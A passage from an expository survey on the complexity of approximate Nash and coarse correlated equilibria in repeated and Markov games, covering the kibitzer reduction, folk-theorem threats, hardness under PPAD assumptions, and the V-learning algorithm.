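An algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou finds a $\tfrac12$-Nash equilibrium of any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Pick any action $a$ for player 1, let $b$ be player 2's best reply to $a$, and let $a'$ be player 1's best reply to $b$. Player 2 plays $b$, and player 1 plays $a$ or $a'$ with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 can gain by deviating only in the half of cases where it plays $a$, and player 2 only in the half where player 1 plays $a'$, so neither gains more than 1/2 on average.

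Later polynomial-time algorithms lowered this to 0.382, 0.364 and then 0.3393, which remained the best for fifteen years until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* lowered it to about 0.3095. The guarantees for the two previous algorithms were tight, so a better analysis could not have improved them. Li and Li keep the first phase of those algorithms, which reduces the larger of the two players' regrets until no small change lowers it further, but they construct the final strategies differently. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

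This progress limits what the reduction can prove about Markov games. A sparse $\varepsilon$-CCE of the repeated game gives a $5\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of $G$, but Li and Li's algorithm already finds a $5\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.062. The reduction therefore leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could bring every player's average regret down to, for example, 0.1 when an episode's total reward lies between $-1$ and 1.

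Nobody knows where between the small constant in Rubinstein's theorem and 0.3095 the two-player problem becomes hard. The problem gets harder with more players. Deng and colleagues proved that, under ETH for PPAD, for every $\varepsilon<1$ there is a fixed number of players at which finding an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time.

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game with $N$ actions per player has an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in which each player uses only about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ actions, so exhaustive search finds one in time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, September 2026) proves that this search is close to optimal when $\varepsilon$ goes to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$. In that case, no algorithm runs in time $N^{(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{1-c}}$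 for any constant $c>0$. Earlier techniques gave a lower bound with only $\log N/\varepsilon$ in the exponent, which is a hundred times smaller at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

Golowich's proof assumes two conjectures, ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD. The second implies that it is hard to find strategies that are nearly optimal for most players in a certain kind of many-player game. Deng and colleagues report that OpenAI proved PCP for PPAD later the same month, with a reduction that makes the problem only slightly larger. The lower bound therefore now appears to depend only on ETH for PPAD.

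That hypothesis deserves some caution because the original ETH was refuted in October. OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT that refuted it, and one day later Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation, with a proof formalized in Lean. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, by Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), shows that many of the lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that deciding whether a formula of length $L$ is satisfiable takes more than $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time for every constant $\varepsilon>0$, and the new algorithms do not come close to contradicting it.

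ETH for PPAD already allows savings of the size achieved for 3-SAT, so only a much larger saving would weaken Corollary 3.4.

Corollary 3.3 assumes only PPAD ≠ P, which no result from 2026 appears to have proved or refuted. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would find Nash equilibria at any inverse-polynomial accuracy and make the guarantee of 0.3095 pointless, but in October Li and Li still described the smallest error achievable in polynomial time as a fundamental open question. The refutation of ETH does not directly affect PPAD ≠ P, because the new 3-SAT algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time.

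## History-dependent policies, threats and many players

The proof for Markov policies fails when opponents can punish a deviation, because the threat of punishment can keep players at strategies far from any Nash equilibrium of the stage game $G$, the normal-form game they repeat.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Each of two players cooperates or defects, and player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

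| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/5, 3/5 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1/5, 1/5 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players play this game at ten rewarded steps per episode, and both cooperate until someone defects, then defect at every later step. Each earns 6 over the episode. A player who instead defects from rewarded step $k$ onward earns 3/5 at each earlier step, 1 at step $k$ and 1/5 at each later step, for a total of $2.4+0.4k$. This total is 2.8 if the player starts defecting at the first step, 6 at the ninth and 6.4 at the tenth.

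A player gains only by defecting at the last step, which raises its average reward by 0.04 per step. With $K$ steps that give rewards, the gain is $0.4/K$ per step, so in a long episode the rule is almost an exact equilibrium. Yet at every step the players reach, each could gain 0.4 if that step were the whole game.

The proof fails because the deviation changes the opponent's later play, not because the player can't forecast that play. There is only one joint policy, so a player who opts out knows exactly what the opponent will do, including that it will defect forever after a defection.

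In an exact equilibrium, the players would defect at every step. Otherwise there would be a last step at which some player cooperates with positive probability. That player could defect there and at every later step, gaining at that step and losing nothing afterwards, because everyone was going to defect anyway. This argument does not repair the proof, because a regret guarantee yields only approximate equilibria.

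In the dilemma, the punishment is a Nash equilibrium of $G$, so a search through all possible histories would eventually find one. This is not true in general. In the earlier game between a worker and a manager, suppose the worker always works, and the manager trusts until the worker shirks and then inspects forever. The worker can gain at most 1/2 over the whole episode, by shirking once, and the manager already earns the highest possible payoff. But when the manager trusts, the worker could gain 1/2 at that step by shirking, and when the manager inspects, the manager could gain 1/4 by trusting. The stage profile at every history is therefore at best a 1/4-Nash equilibrium.

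### The folk theorem

These examples are cases of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes et al., 2007; presented at STOC 2008) explains it in terms of each player's minmax payoff, the lowest expected payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. Suppose the players can reach some combination of average payoffs by mixing outcomes of the stage game, and it gives everyone at least their minmax payoff. They agree on a schedule of actions that produces these averages, and if someone departs from it, the others switch permanently to the strategies that hold that player to the minmax payoff. If the game is repeated infinitely and each player's payoff is the long-run average, nobody gains by departing.

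The folk theorem suggested that equilibria of repeated games might be easy to compute even though those of one-shot games are not. With two players, the minmax payoffs are the values of two zero-sum games, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

Computing the threats is already hard with three players. Borgs and colleagues proved this with a reduction from 3-coloring, the NP-hard problem of coloring a graph's nodes with three colors so that neighbors differ. In their game, two punishers each name a node of an $n$-node graph and a color for it. The third player picks one punisher and guesses their node, and wins a payoff of 1 if the guess is right or if the punishers' choices clash, that is, if they give one node two colors or two neighbors the same color. If a valid coloring exists, each punisher can draw a node at random and name its color in that coloring, and the third player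 then wins with probability $1/n$. If none exists, punishers who choose independently clash often enough that the third player can win with probability at least $1/n+1/(3n^2)$.

An equilibrium need not use the harshest possible threats, so this does not show that equilibria are hard to find. Borgs and colleagues showed that they are by constructing a game in which threats achieve nothing.

### A player whom nobody can threaten

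The construction adds one player to $G$, called the kibitzer after the Yiddish word for an onlooker who offers advice. The ordinary players $1,\dots,m$ choose actions $x=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ of $G$. The kibitzer chooses a pair $(j,a)$, which names a player $j$ and an alternative action $a$ for that player. The kibitzer then receives

$$u_j(a,x_{-j})-u_j(x),$$

which is what player $j$ would have gained in $G$ by playing $a$. Player $j$ pays this amount, and everyone else gets nothing. If the advice is worse than what player $j$ did, the amount is negative and the kibitzer pays player $j$. The ordinary players no longer receive the payoffs of $G$ itself.

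If two players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the kibitzer can advise player 1 to defect and collect 2/5 from player 1. If both defect, the kibitzer loses 1/5 by advising either of them to cooperate and gains nothing by advising them to defect. In general, the kibitzer's best advice earns the largest gain that any ordinary player could make in $G$ by switching actions alone. It earns nothing if and only if the ordinary players are at a Nash equilibrium of $G$.

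The other players cannot force the kibitzer's expected reward below zero. Whatever mixed strategies they use, the kibitzer can name player 1 and draw the advised action from player 1's own mixed strategy. The advised action then has the same distribution as player 1's real action and faces the same opponents, so the kibitzer's expected reward is zero. The best advice earns at least as much, so the most the other players can do to punish a kibitzer who deviates is hold its expected reward to zero afterwards.

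Every ordinary player can also secure zero by playing a best reply in $G$ to the other ordinary players, because no advice can then improve on the player's action. Since the payments always add up to zero, everyone earns exactly zero in any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If the ordinary players were not playing a Nash equilibrium of $G$ at some step, the kibitzer could collect a positive amount there and secure zero at every later step. So in an exact equilibrium of the repeated game, the ordinary players play a Nash equilibrium of $G$ at every step that play reaches.

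The argument works only if the ordinary players randomize independently. If they shared random bits, the kibitzer would earn nothing from even the best advice whenever their joint distribution was a CCE of $G$, and CCEs are easy to find.

Borgs and colleagues concluded that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated three-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, under randomized reductions. This holds at every inverse-polynomial accuracy, even if all payoffs are $-1$, 0 or 1. They also concluded that with three or more players, no efficient general-purpose strategy is always a best reply when everyone else uses it too, so a player whose opponents all run a no-regret algorithm may do better by not running it. They treat the entire run of rounds as a single game, whereas regret in a Markov game accounts for opponents' reactions to a deviation only within an episode.

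### From low regret to a Nash equilibrium

Foster and colleagues combined the kibitzer with the forecasting argument. In a Nash equilibrium, the kibitzer knows the others' strategies and can work out the best advice. In a CCE, the mediator draws one of $T$ joint policies, and a kibitzer that opts out does not know which. The kibitzer therefore runs the aggregating algorithm, which weights each policy by how well it has predicted the actions so far.

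The bound on the forecaster's log loss still holds when policies depend on history, because it only requires each policy on the list to assign a probability to every next action after any history. A policy's forecasts also include any punishments it would carry out.

Suppose two ordinary players and a kibitzer play for $H$ steps, with all payments divided by $H$, and the uniform mixture of the $T$ policies is an $\varepsilon$-CCE. A player who opts out forecasts each ordinary opponent separately. For each opponent, the expected total-variation distance between forecast and truth, summed over the episode, is at most $\sqrt{H\ln T/2}$. Payments lie between $-1/H$ and $1/H$, so errors about one opponent reduce the player's expected payoff over the episode by at most $e=\sqrt{2\ln T/H}$.

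1. Player 1 opts out and plays a best reply in $G$ to its forecast of player 2. If the forecast were exact, player 1 could not lose, whatever the kibitzer advised. Player 1 therefore earns at least $-e$, however the others react.
2. Opting out gains at most $\varepsilon$, so player 1 earns at least $-\varepsilon-e$ by following the mediator. The same holds for player 2.
3. The payments add up to zero, so the kibitzer earns at most $2\varepsilon+2e$ by following the mediator and at most $3\varepsilon+2e$ by opting out.
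4. Now the kibitzer opts out and at each step gives the best advice against its forecasts of both players. Let $g_h\ge0$ be the most that either player could gain in $G$ at step $h$ if both played exactly as forecast. The kibitzer earns at least the average of the $g_h$, minus $2e$ for the errors in two forecasts.

The expected average of the $g_h$ is therefore at most $3\varepsilon+4e$. By Markov's inequality, the average in a single episode is at most $6\varepsilon+8e$ with probability at least 1/2. When this happens, the pair of forecasts at some step is a $(6\varepsilon+8e)$-Nash equilibrium of $G$. With a million policies, a million steps and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $6\varepsilon+8e$ is about 0.10.

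The kibitzer forecasts each player separately because the approximate equilibrium here is a pair of forecasts. A single forecast of both players' actions would be a mixture of the $T$ product strategies. Such a mixture is usually correlated, and a correlated strategy cannot be a Nash equilibrium.

### Finding the equilibrium by simulation

For Markov policies, the search tested every step of every policy, and the aggregating algorithm appeared only in the proof. With history-dependent policies, a player may use a different strategy after every history, and there are too many histories to test. If $G$ has ten actions per player, then the kibitzer has twenty and each step has 2,000 joint actions, which gives about $5\times10^{29}$ possible histories by the tenth step. The argument guarantees a good pair of forecasts only along the histories that arise when the kibitzer opts out and follows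 its forecasts, so the search has to generate one of those histories.

Foster and colleagues do this by playing out an episode on the computer:

1. Run the hypothetical sparse-CCE method on the kibitzer game to get $T$ joint policies, and draw one of them at random.
2. At each step, use the actions so far to compute the forecast for each ordinary player.
3. Estimate the kibitzer's reward for every piece of advice against these forecasts. If even the best advice earns almost nothing, stop and output the forecasts as an approximate Nash equilibrium.
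4. Otherwise, draw the ordinary players' actions from the policy chosen in item 1, let the kibitzer give the best advice, and go on to the next step.

Each run succeeds with probability at least 1/3, and repeated runs make the chance that all of them fail as small as desired. Because the search is random, the hardness result requires the assumption PPAD ⊄ RP instead of PPAD ≠ P.

The simulation must also compute what each policy would do after the current history, so the policies must be given as programs of bounded size. Foster and colleagues represent each player's policy at each step by a circuit of size at most $N$. Any Markov policy whose probabilities have short descriptions meets this condition for a polynomial $N$.

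The players need to see one another's actions to make forecasts. In the Markov-policy proof, they saw these actions through record states. Here the game has only one state, so the players learn the actions from their rewards instead. Each reward includes a tiny extra amount whose binary digits encode the joint action, and these amounts add at most $\varepsilon^3$ to a player's total reward in an episode. With only one state, the game is a normal-form game that three players repeat a fixed number of times, so the hardness does not come from transitions between states.

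### Three players: Theorem 4.3 and Corollary 4.4

Theorem 4.3 concerns a method that takes any three-player Markov game of size at most $n$ and finds, in time $U$, a list of $T$ product policies that form an $\varepsilon$-CCE. The policies may depend on history, but circuits of size $N$ must be able to compute them. If

$$1<T<\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2n}{16}\right),$$

then a randomized algorithm finds a $50\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of any two-player game with $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ actions, with failure probability at most $\delta$. Its running time is a polynomial in $n$, $T$, $N$, $U$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

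The limit on $T$ makes $e$ at most about $\varepsilon/2$, so the four-step argument gives a $10\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The theorem's constant is larger partly to allow for errors from estimating rewards by sampling.

Corollary 4.4 turns this into a statement about polynomial-time algorithms. Suppose that, for some constant $C>4$, such an algorithm takes any three-player Markov game of size $n$ and outputs $n^C$ product policies, each computable by circuits of size $n^C$, under which every player's average regret is at most $n^{-1/C}$. Then PPAD ⊆ RP, which means that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD. (The informal version in the paper's introduction gives PPAD ⊆ RP as the assumption, which is a misprint for PPAD ⊄ RP.)

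So, if PPAD ⊄ RP, no polynomial-time algorithm of this kind can guarantee low regret to all three players, even if the players can use memory and one program controls them all and knows the game. The corollary is stronger than the result for Markov policies because it also covers history-dependent policies, but weaker because it needs a third player and a slightly stronger assumption.

As before, because of Li and Li's algorithm, Theorem 4.3 as stated has consequences only at high accuracy, for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.006. If the theorem had $10\varepsilon$ in place of $50\varepsilon$, the limit would be about 0.03.

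The circuit condition matters. Suppose players can keep private information during an episode, such as a secret key, and deviators are limited to polynomial-time computation. If public-key encryption is secure, approximate equilibria of repeated games with any fixed number of players can then be computed in polynomial time. Two players can use encrypted messages to agree on random bits that a third cannot read, and then correlate their play against the third player. This does not contradict Theorem 4.3, because its definition of regret allows comparison policies of any complexity, including ones that break the encryption, and because small circuits generally cannot compute the next action of a player with a secret key from the player's visible history alone.

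### Why two players remain open

The same reduction cannot work for two players, because two-player repeated games are easy. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, used the folk theorem to compute a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game that repeats forever with average payoffs. Foster and colleagues note that one can extend this method to a finite number of steps. An approximate version for $K$ steps works as follows:

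1. For each player, use linear programming to find the minmax payoff and the opponent's strategy that enforces it.
2. Use linear programming again to find a distribution over action pairs that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs. One exists, because a Nash equilibrium gives each player at least that much. The program has only three constraints besides non-negativity, so some solution uses at most three action pairs.
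3. Play these pairs in a fixed order with roughly the right frequencies, spread evenly over the episode.
4. If a player departs from this order, the opponent uses the punishing strategy from then on.

At any point, the rest of the schedule gives each player at least the minmax payoff per step, up to a constant total. A player who deviates from the schedule so gains at most a constant over the episode, or on the order of $1/K$ per step. If both players use this policy in every episode, their average regret is equally small, and one joint policy is enough.

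The method does not carry over to general two-player Markov games, because a threat works only if the opponent can still lower the deviating player's rewards. A deviation might lead to a state after which no one's actions affect the rewards, so the opponent could not punish it. A hardness proof for two players would have to use transitions like this, which the kibitzer game does not have.

Foster and colleagues left open whether computing sparse CCEs in history-dependent policies is hard for two players, and nobody appears to have settled the question by December 2026. Anagnostides and colleagues adapted the reduction to extensive-form games later in 2023, but their games also use a kibitzer and have three players, and they list the two-player case as open. Yorulmaz and colleagues mention no progress on it in their September 2026 review of hardness results for Markov games.

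Extensive-form games also show how much the compact form of a Markov game matters. To predict its opponents within $\varepsilon$ on average, the kibitzer needs the stage game to repeat on the order of $\log T/\varepsilon^2$ times. In a Markov game these repetitions only lengthen the horizon, but a game tree needs a separate node for every history, so its size grows like $n^{\log T/\varepsilon^2}$ for a stage game with $n$ actions. This is why Anagnostides and colleagues could rule out only lists of policies much shorter than polynomial in the size of the tree, while Foster and colleagues ruled out every polynomial length.

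### Many players and unknown payoffs

All these results apply to known games and depend on complexity assumptions. For unknown games with many players, Foster and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing power.

They count queries. In one query, the algorithm names a step, a state and a joint action, and learns every player's exact reward and the exact probabilities of the next state. Players learn less at one step of an episode, because they see only a sample of the next state and cannot choose where to start.

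Theorem 5.2 covers Markov games with $m+1$ players and at most $2m^6$ states, steps and actions per player. There are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that any algorithm that outputs fewer than $\exp(cm)$ product policies with average regret at most $\varepsilon/(10m)$ for every player must make at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries. The policies can be history-dependent, and the circuits that describe them can be any size. An algorithm that makes polynomially many queries per episode therefore needs exponentially many episodes to reach regret $o(T/m)$.

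The proof starts from a result that Rubinstein published in 2016 about randomized algorithms that query joint actions, where each query reveals every player's payoff. For some constant accuracy, any such algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of every $m$-player game with two actions per player, with probability at least 2/3, must make $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries. A game with 30 players has over a billion joint actions, and choosing the queries cleverly cannot avoid exponential growth in the number of players.

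The kibitzer game extends this bound to regret. Each query about the kibitzer game can be answered with at most two queries about $G$, one for the joint action that the ordinary players chose and one for the same joint action with the named player's choice replaced by the kibitzer's advice. If a method finds a sparse CCE of the kibitzer game with $Q$ queries, the simulation finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of $G$ with about $2Q$ queries, plus a polynomial number to play out the episode. This total must be exponential in $m$, so $Q$ must be too.

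Two details of the construction matter only when $m$ is large. Computing the kibitzer's best advice exactly would require averaging over all $2^m$ joint actions, so the simulation averages over random samples from the forecasts instead. Record states would also require one state for each joint action, so the construction encodes the joint action in the last digits of a reward, using a number of bits that grows only slightly faster than $m$.

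The allowed regret shrinks like $1/m$ because the argument sums the gains that all $m+1$ players could make by deviating. If each could gain $\varepsilon$, the kibitzer's best advice could earn about $(m+1)\varepsilon$, which has to stay below a constant. The forecast errors also add up across players, so the construction needs a horizon on the order of $m^5$. The theorem does not settle whether polynomially many queries could bring every player's average regret down to a fixed level, such as 0.01, as the number of players grows.

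The number of players does not hinder no-regret learning in a normal-form game, because the regret bound of Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, does not depend on it. If 100 players with two actions each run Exp3, each player's expected average regret falls to 0.001 after about 2.8 million rounds, although the game has about $10^{30}$ joint actions. The players reach a CCE without learning most of the game's payoffs, since each round uses only one joint action. In the repeated kibitzer game, by contrast, achieving regret of order $T/m$ with a small enough constant would amount to finding a Nash equilibrium, which requires exponentially many queries.

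## V-learning: computing an equilibrium without low regret

A coarse correlated equilibrium of a finite-horizon Markov game is easy to compute if it does not have to be sparse. With an algorithm called V-learning, players can learn one without knowing the game, each from its own observations. They need shared random bits only afterwards, to play the equilibrium.

### Solving a known game from the last step

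If the game is known, Golowich shows how to work backwards, with rewards here between 0 and $1/H$:

1. At the last step every state is a normal-form game, because nothing comes after it. Find an $\varepsilon$-CCE of each of these games, by linear programming or by running Hedge for every player, and record player $i$'s expected payoff as $V_{i,H}(s)$.
2. At an earlier step $h$, give the joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ the payoff $R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)V_{i,h+1}(s')$. This is again a normal-form game. Find an $\varepsilon$-CCE of it and record the payoffs.
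3. Continue until step 1.

The result is one joint distribution over actions for each state and step, from which the players draw a joint action using shared random bits. No player can gain more than $\varepsilon H$ over the episode by ignoring the draws and choosing its own actions. The proof is by backward induction. If a player who deviates after step $h$ can gain at most $\varepsilon(H-h)$ from any state, then deviating at step $h$ as well adds at most $\varepsilon$, because the joint action at step $h$ is drawn from an $\varepsilon$-CCE of a game whose payoffs include expected future rewards. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, treat this method as folklore. The method works backward from the last step, so it doesn't apply to games without one, where a stationary equilibrium can be much harder to find.

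Memory does not help the deviating player, because the players make a fresh draw at every step. Suppose a win in rock–paper–scissors earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. If a mediator picks one of the six pairs without a tie at random, each player wins half the time. A player who opts out wins only a third of the time, because the opponent still shows each sign equally often, so the mediator's distribution is a CCE. Now suppose the players play ten times per episode and see each other's signs. If the mediator makes a new draw each time, following the mediator earns 5 on average and opting out earns 3.33. If the mediator instead draws one pair and repeats it, opting out can earn 9.33, because the player sees the opponent's sign in the first step and can beat it in the other nine, as in ten-step matching pennies.

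### Learning an unknown game

When the players do not know the rewards and transitions, playing at random to estimate the game and then working backwards can fail. Golowich gives a one-player example in which, at each step, one of two actions leads onward and the other leads to a dead end with no reward. The player receives a reward only after completing the whole correct sequence. With 60 steps, random play reaches the halfway point about once in a billion episodes.

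V-learning, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented in *V-Learning*, explores by being optimistic. Rewards in their paper lie between 0 and 1 per step, so an episode can earn up to $H$. Each player keeps a value estimate $V_h(s)$, a visit count and a bandit learner for every state and step. The estimate starts at $H-h+1$, the most that anyone could still earn. When play reaches $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, the player does the following:

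1. It draws an action from the bandit learner's current distribution, and observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It updates a running estimate, $\tilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\tilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big)$, and sets $V_h(s)$ to this number or to $H-h+1$, whichever is smaller.
3. It gives the bandit learner $r+V_{h+1}(s')$, suitably rescaled, as the payoff of the action it chose.

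The bonus $\beta_t$ is of order $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $A$ is the player's number of actions. It keeps estimates high for states with few visits. In the example with dead ends, the estimate for a dead end falls as visits accumulate, while the states further along keep their high initial values, so the learner moves toward them.

The learning rate is $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$, which puts most of the weight on recent visits. When $H=10$, the first half of a long series of visits gets about 0.05% of the weight, and the last tenth gets about 69%. Early visits should get little weight because they used poor estimates of the next step's value. This learning rate also limits how much errors grow as they pass backwards through the episode. Each step multiplies them by at most $1+1/H$, so all $H$ steps multiply them by at most $e\approx2.72$.

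The algorithm takes its name from the fact that it estimates the value of states but not of joint actions. With ten players and ten actions each, a table of joint actions would have ten billion entries per state and step. Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning finds an $\varepsilon$-CCE after about

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $A$ is now the largest number of actions that any single player has. With ten players, ten actions each, ten states and ten steps, that is on the order of $10^7$ episodes for $\varepsilon=1$, a tenth of the largest possible reward. The best earlier bound was $H^4S^2\prod_jA_j/\varepsilon^2$, or $10^{16}$ episodes in this example. No algorithm can do better than order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, so V-learning is at most a factor of about $H^2$ from optimal.

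The proof applies the normal-form argument at each state and step. Successive visits to a state are like rounds of a normal-form game whose payoffs change as the opponents' strategies and the player's estimates for the next step change. Each player's bandit learner has low regret at each state however the payoffs change, so the mixture of the strategies used across the visits is approximately a CCE of the local game. The remaining step is to combine these local equilibria into a policy for the whole episode.

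### Resampling past episodes

After $K$ episodes of independent learning, the players stop learning and play an output policy built from their records. In each new episode they proceed as follows:

1. Using shared random bits, they pick one of the $K$ learning episodes, each equally likely. Call its number $k$.
2. At step $h$ in state $s$, they consider the learning episodes before $k$ in which play was in $s$ at step $h$. They draw one of these with shared random bits, with the same weights as in the value estimate, so that recent visits are more likely. Its number becomes the new $k$.
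3. Each player draws its action, now with private randomness, from the strategy it used at that state and step in episode $k$.
4. They go on to the next step with the new $k$.

For example, the players might start with episode 800, use their strategies from episode 790 at the first step, and use those from episode 741 at the second. The episode number only decreases, which matches how the players formed their value estimates. The estimate that a player used at step 1 of episode 790 reflected what had happened at step 2 in earlier episodes.

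A player who deviates can learn something about $k$ by watching the others, but this does not help much. In their proof, Jin and colleagues in effect tell the deviating player the current $k$ after every step. Even then, the player's best reply earns little more than following the policy, because the policy that continues from any $k$, with a new $k$ drawn at each remaining step, is itself approximately an equilibrium of those steps.

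The players need to share only the random numbers. They never see one another's actions or payoffs, and each stores only its own strategies. For a game of the size above, each episode needs at most eleven draws from up to ten million possibilities, or roughly 256 random bits.

### Why the learning phase cannot have low regret

Jin and colleagues' guarantee covers the output policy but not the $K$ episodes in which the players learn. The players independently follow Markov policies in those episodes, so if they all had low regret, their play would amount to a sparse CCE. Foster and colleagues therefore conclude, assuming PPAD ≠ P, that in some games at least one player must have high regret while learning. Because V-learning is randomized, this conclusion strictly needs PPAD ⊄ RP, the assumption in Golowich's version.

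The same $K$ joint policies therefore form an approximate equilibrium if the players redraw from them at every step, but not in general if they draw one and follow it for the whole episode, because a player with memory can then work out which one was drawn.

### How many product policies does the output mix?

The output policy must also be a mixture of product policies, because once the players have made all their shared draws, only private randomness is left. Foster and colleagues count the policies by supposing that the players make every draw before the episode starts. They need a first episode number $k$, for which there are $K$ choices. Then, for every combination of step, state and current $k$, they need to know which earlier episode to jump to. There are $KHS$ such combinations with at most $K$ choices each, so the output is a mixture of at most

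$$K^{KHS+1}$$

product policies. These policies are not Markov, since the current $k$ depends on the states that play has passed through. The mixture is not uniform either, but a uniform one with about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many policies comes within $\varepsilon$ of it.

With ten states, ten steps and ten million episodes, this bound has about seven billion digits. V-learning can still run in polynomial time because the players don't have to write out the list and only make the draws they need, one per step.

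Foster and colleagues' hardness theorem for history-dependent policies covers lists of up to $\exp(\varepsilon^2n/16)$ policies, where $n$ is the size of the game. V-learning does not contradict the theorem because its list is longer. The length of its list is the exponential of a polynomial in $H$, $S$, $A$ and $1/\varepsilon$. When $1/\varepsilon$ is polynomial in the size of the game, this length and the theorem's limit agree up to a polynomial in the exponent, so hardness cannot extend to lists much longer than the theorem covers.

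The proof of hardness bounds the forecasting errors of a player who opts out, but this bound is useful only if the logarithm of the list's length is small compared with the number of steps, $H$. For V-learning, that logarithm can be as large as $(KHS+1)\ln K$, which is far more than $H$, so the bound no longer helps. The reduction would also have to keep a weight for every policy on the list.

Backward induction gives a shorter list of policies, but it is still far too long. Suppose Hedge finds each local equilibrium as a mixture of $L$ product strategies. There are $L^{HS}$ ways to choose one of the $L$ in advance for each state and step, and each way gives a product Markov policy. With ten actions per player and a local error of 0.01, $L$ is 11,513, so with ten states and ten steps the list has about $10^{406}$ policies.

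### What shared random bits buy

If the players may use shared random bits during play, they can achieve low regret by running V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ episodes and playing its output policy in the rest. When total rewards are bounded, each episode adds at most a constant to any player's regret, so the learning episodes add at most order $T^{2/3}$. The output policy is an $\varepsilon$-CCE with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{T^{2/3}}=T^{-1/3}$, so the remaining episodes, fewer than $T$, also add at most order $T^{2/3}$. Foster and colleagues bound the total by $T^{2/3}$ times a polynomial in $H$, $S$ and the largest number of actions.

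In the example with ten states, ten steps and ten actions, and with total rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the players would use 100 million of a trillion episodes for learning. The output would be about a 0.03-CCE, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the players already know the game, they can compute a CCE by backward induction and play it from the first episode.

The same conversion works for any method that learns a CCE. For example, Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm SPoCMAR gives regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Its advantage over V-learning is that it outputs a Markov policy, which uses one joint distribution for each state and step, regardless of earlier play. Earlier algorithms that learned Markov CCEs needed a number of samples exponential in the number of players, while the number SPoCMAR needs grows linearly with the number of players.

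These regret bounds average over the shared random bits, just as the usual definition of regret averages over private ones, and they fail without that averaging. Suppose two players play rock–paper–scissors 100 times per episode for 1,000 episodes, and a shared die chooses one of the six pairs of different moves each time. Each player wins 50 games per episode on average. If the results of the die are held fixed, a policy chosen in hindsight can recognize each episode from its first 15 games, as in the earlier guessing game, and it wins about 90 games per episode.

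Once the shared bits are fixed, every episode's joint policy is a product policy, so low regret for all players would again give a sparse CCE. So the players also cannot get around the theorem by agreeing on a long random string before the first episode and counting it as part of their policies.

V-learning is decentralized in the sense that each player computes alone and sees only the states and its own actions and rewards. It is not independent learning, however, because the players share random bits. They use these bits only once learning is over, and a common seed is easy to arrange when one operator runs all the players in a simulation. But the players must also agree on when to stop learning, and after that they no longer adjust to what happens. Foster and colleagues consider shared randomness too strong an assumption for a separate theory of no-regret learning, because it removes any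 distinction between having low regret and computing an equilibrium, apart from somewhat slower rates. They add that, for normal-form games, no-regret learning is the only known way to reach an equilibrium without shared bits.

### Faster convergence with full information

V-learning's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ because each player learns only from its own path through the game. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2025) assumes much more feedback. In every iteration, each player observes the expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of its actions in every state, given the other players' current strategies. When all players use an optimistic form of Hedge with an adaptive learning rate, the gap to a CCE after $T$ iterations shrinks like $\log T/T$, compared with the best earlier rate of $\log^5T/T$.

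This does not produce low regret over whole episodes either. The proof bounds each player's regret separately at every state and step. The output is again a nested mixture, in which the players draw a past iteration at every step with a shared index.

The constants in the new method's guarantee are large. For two players with ten actions each and ten steps, the guaranteed gap reaches a tenth of the largest possible reward after about 51 billion iterations. Backward induction with Hedge is guaranteed to reach that gap after 11,513 rounds at each of the ten steps. By these guarantees, the new method needs fewer rounds only for gaps below about one part in seven million. Its guarantee is still much better than the previous one, which for this game applied only after about ten trillion iterations. In nine small random games with two players, two states and two steps, the gap fell at about the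 predicted rate.

### Players who see their whole policy in advance

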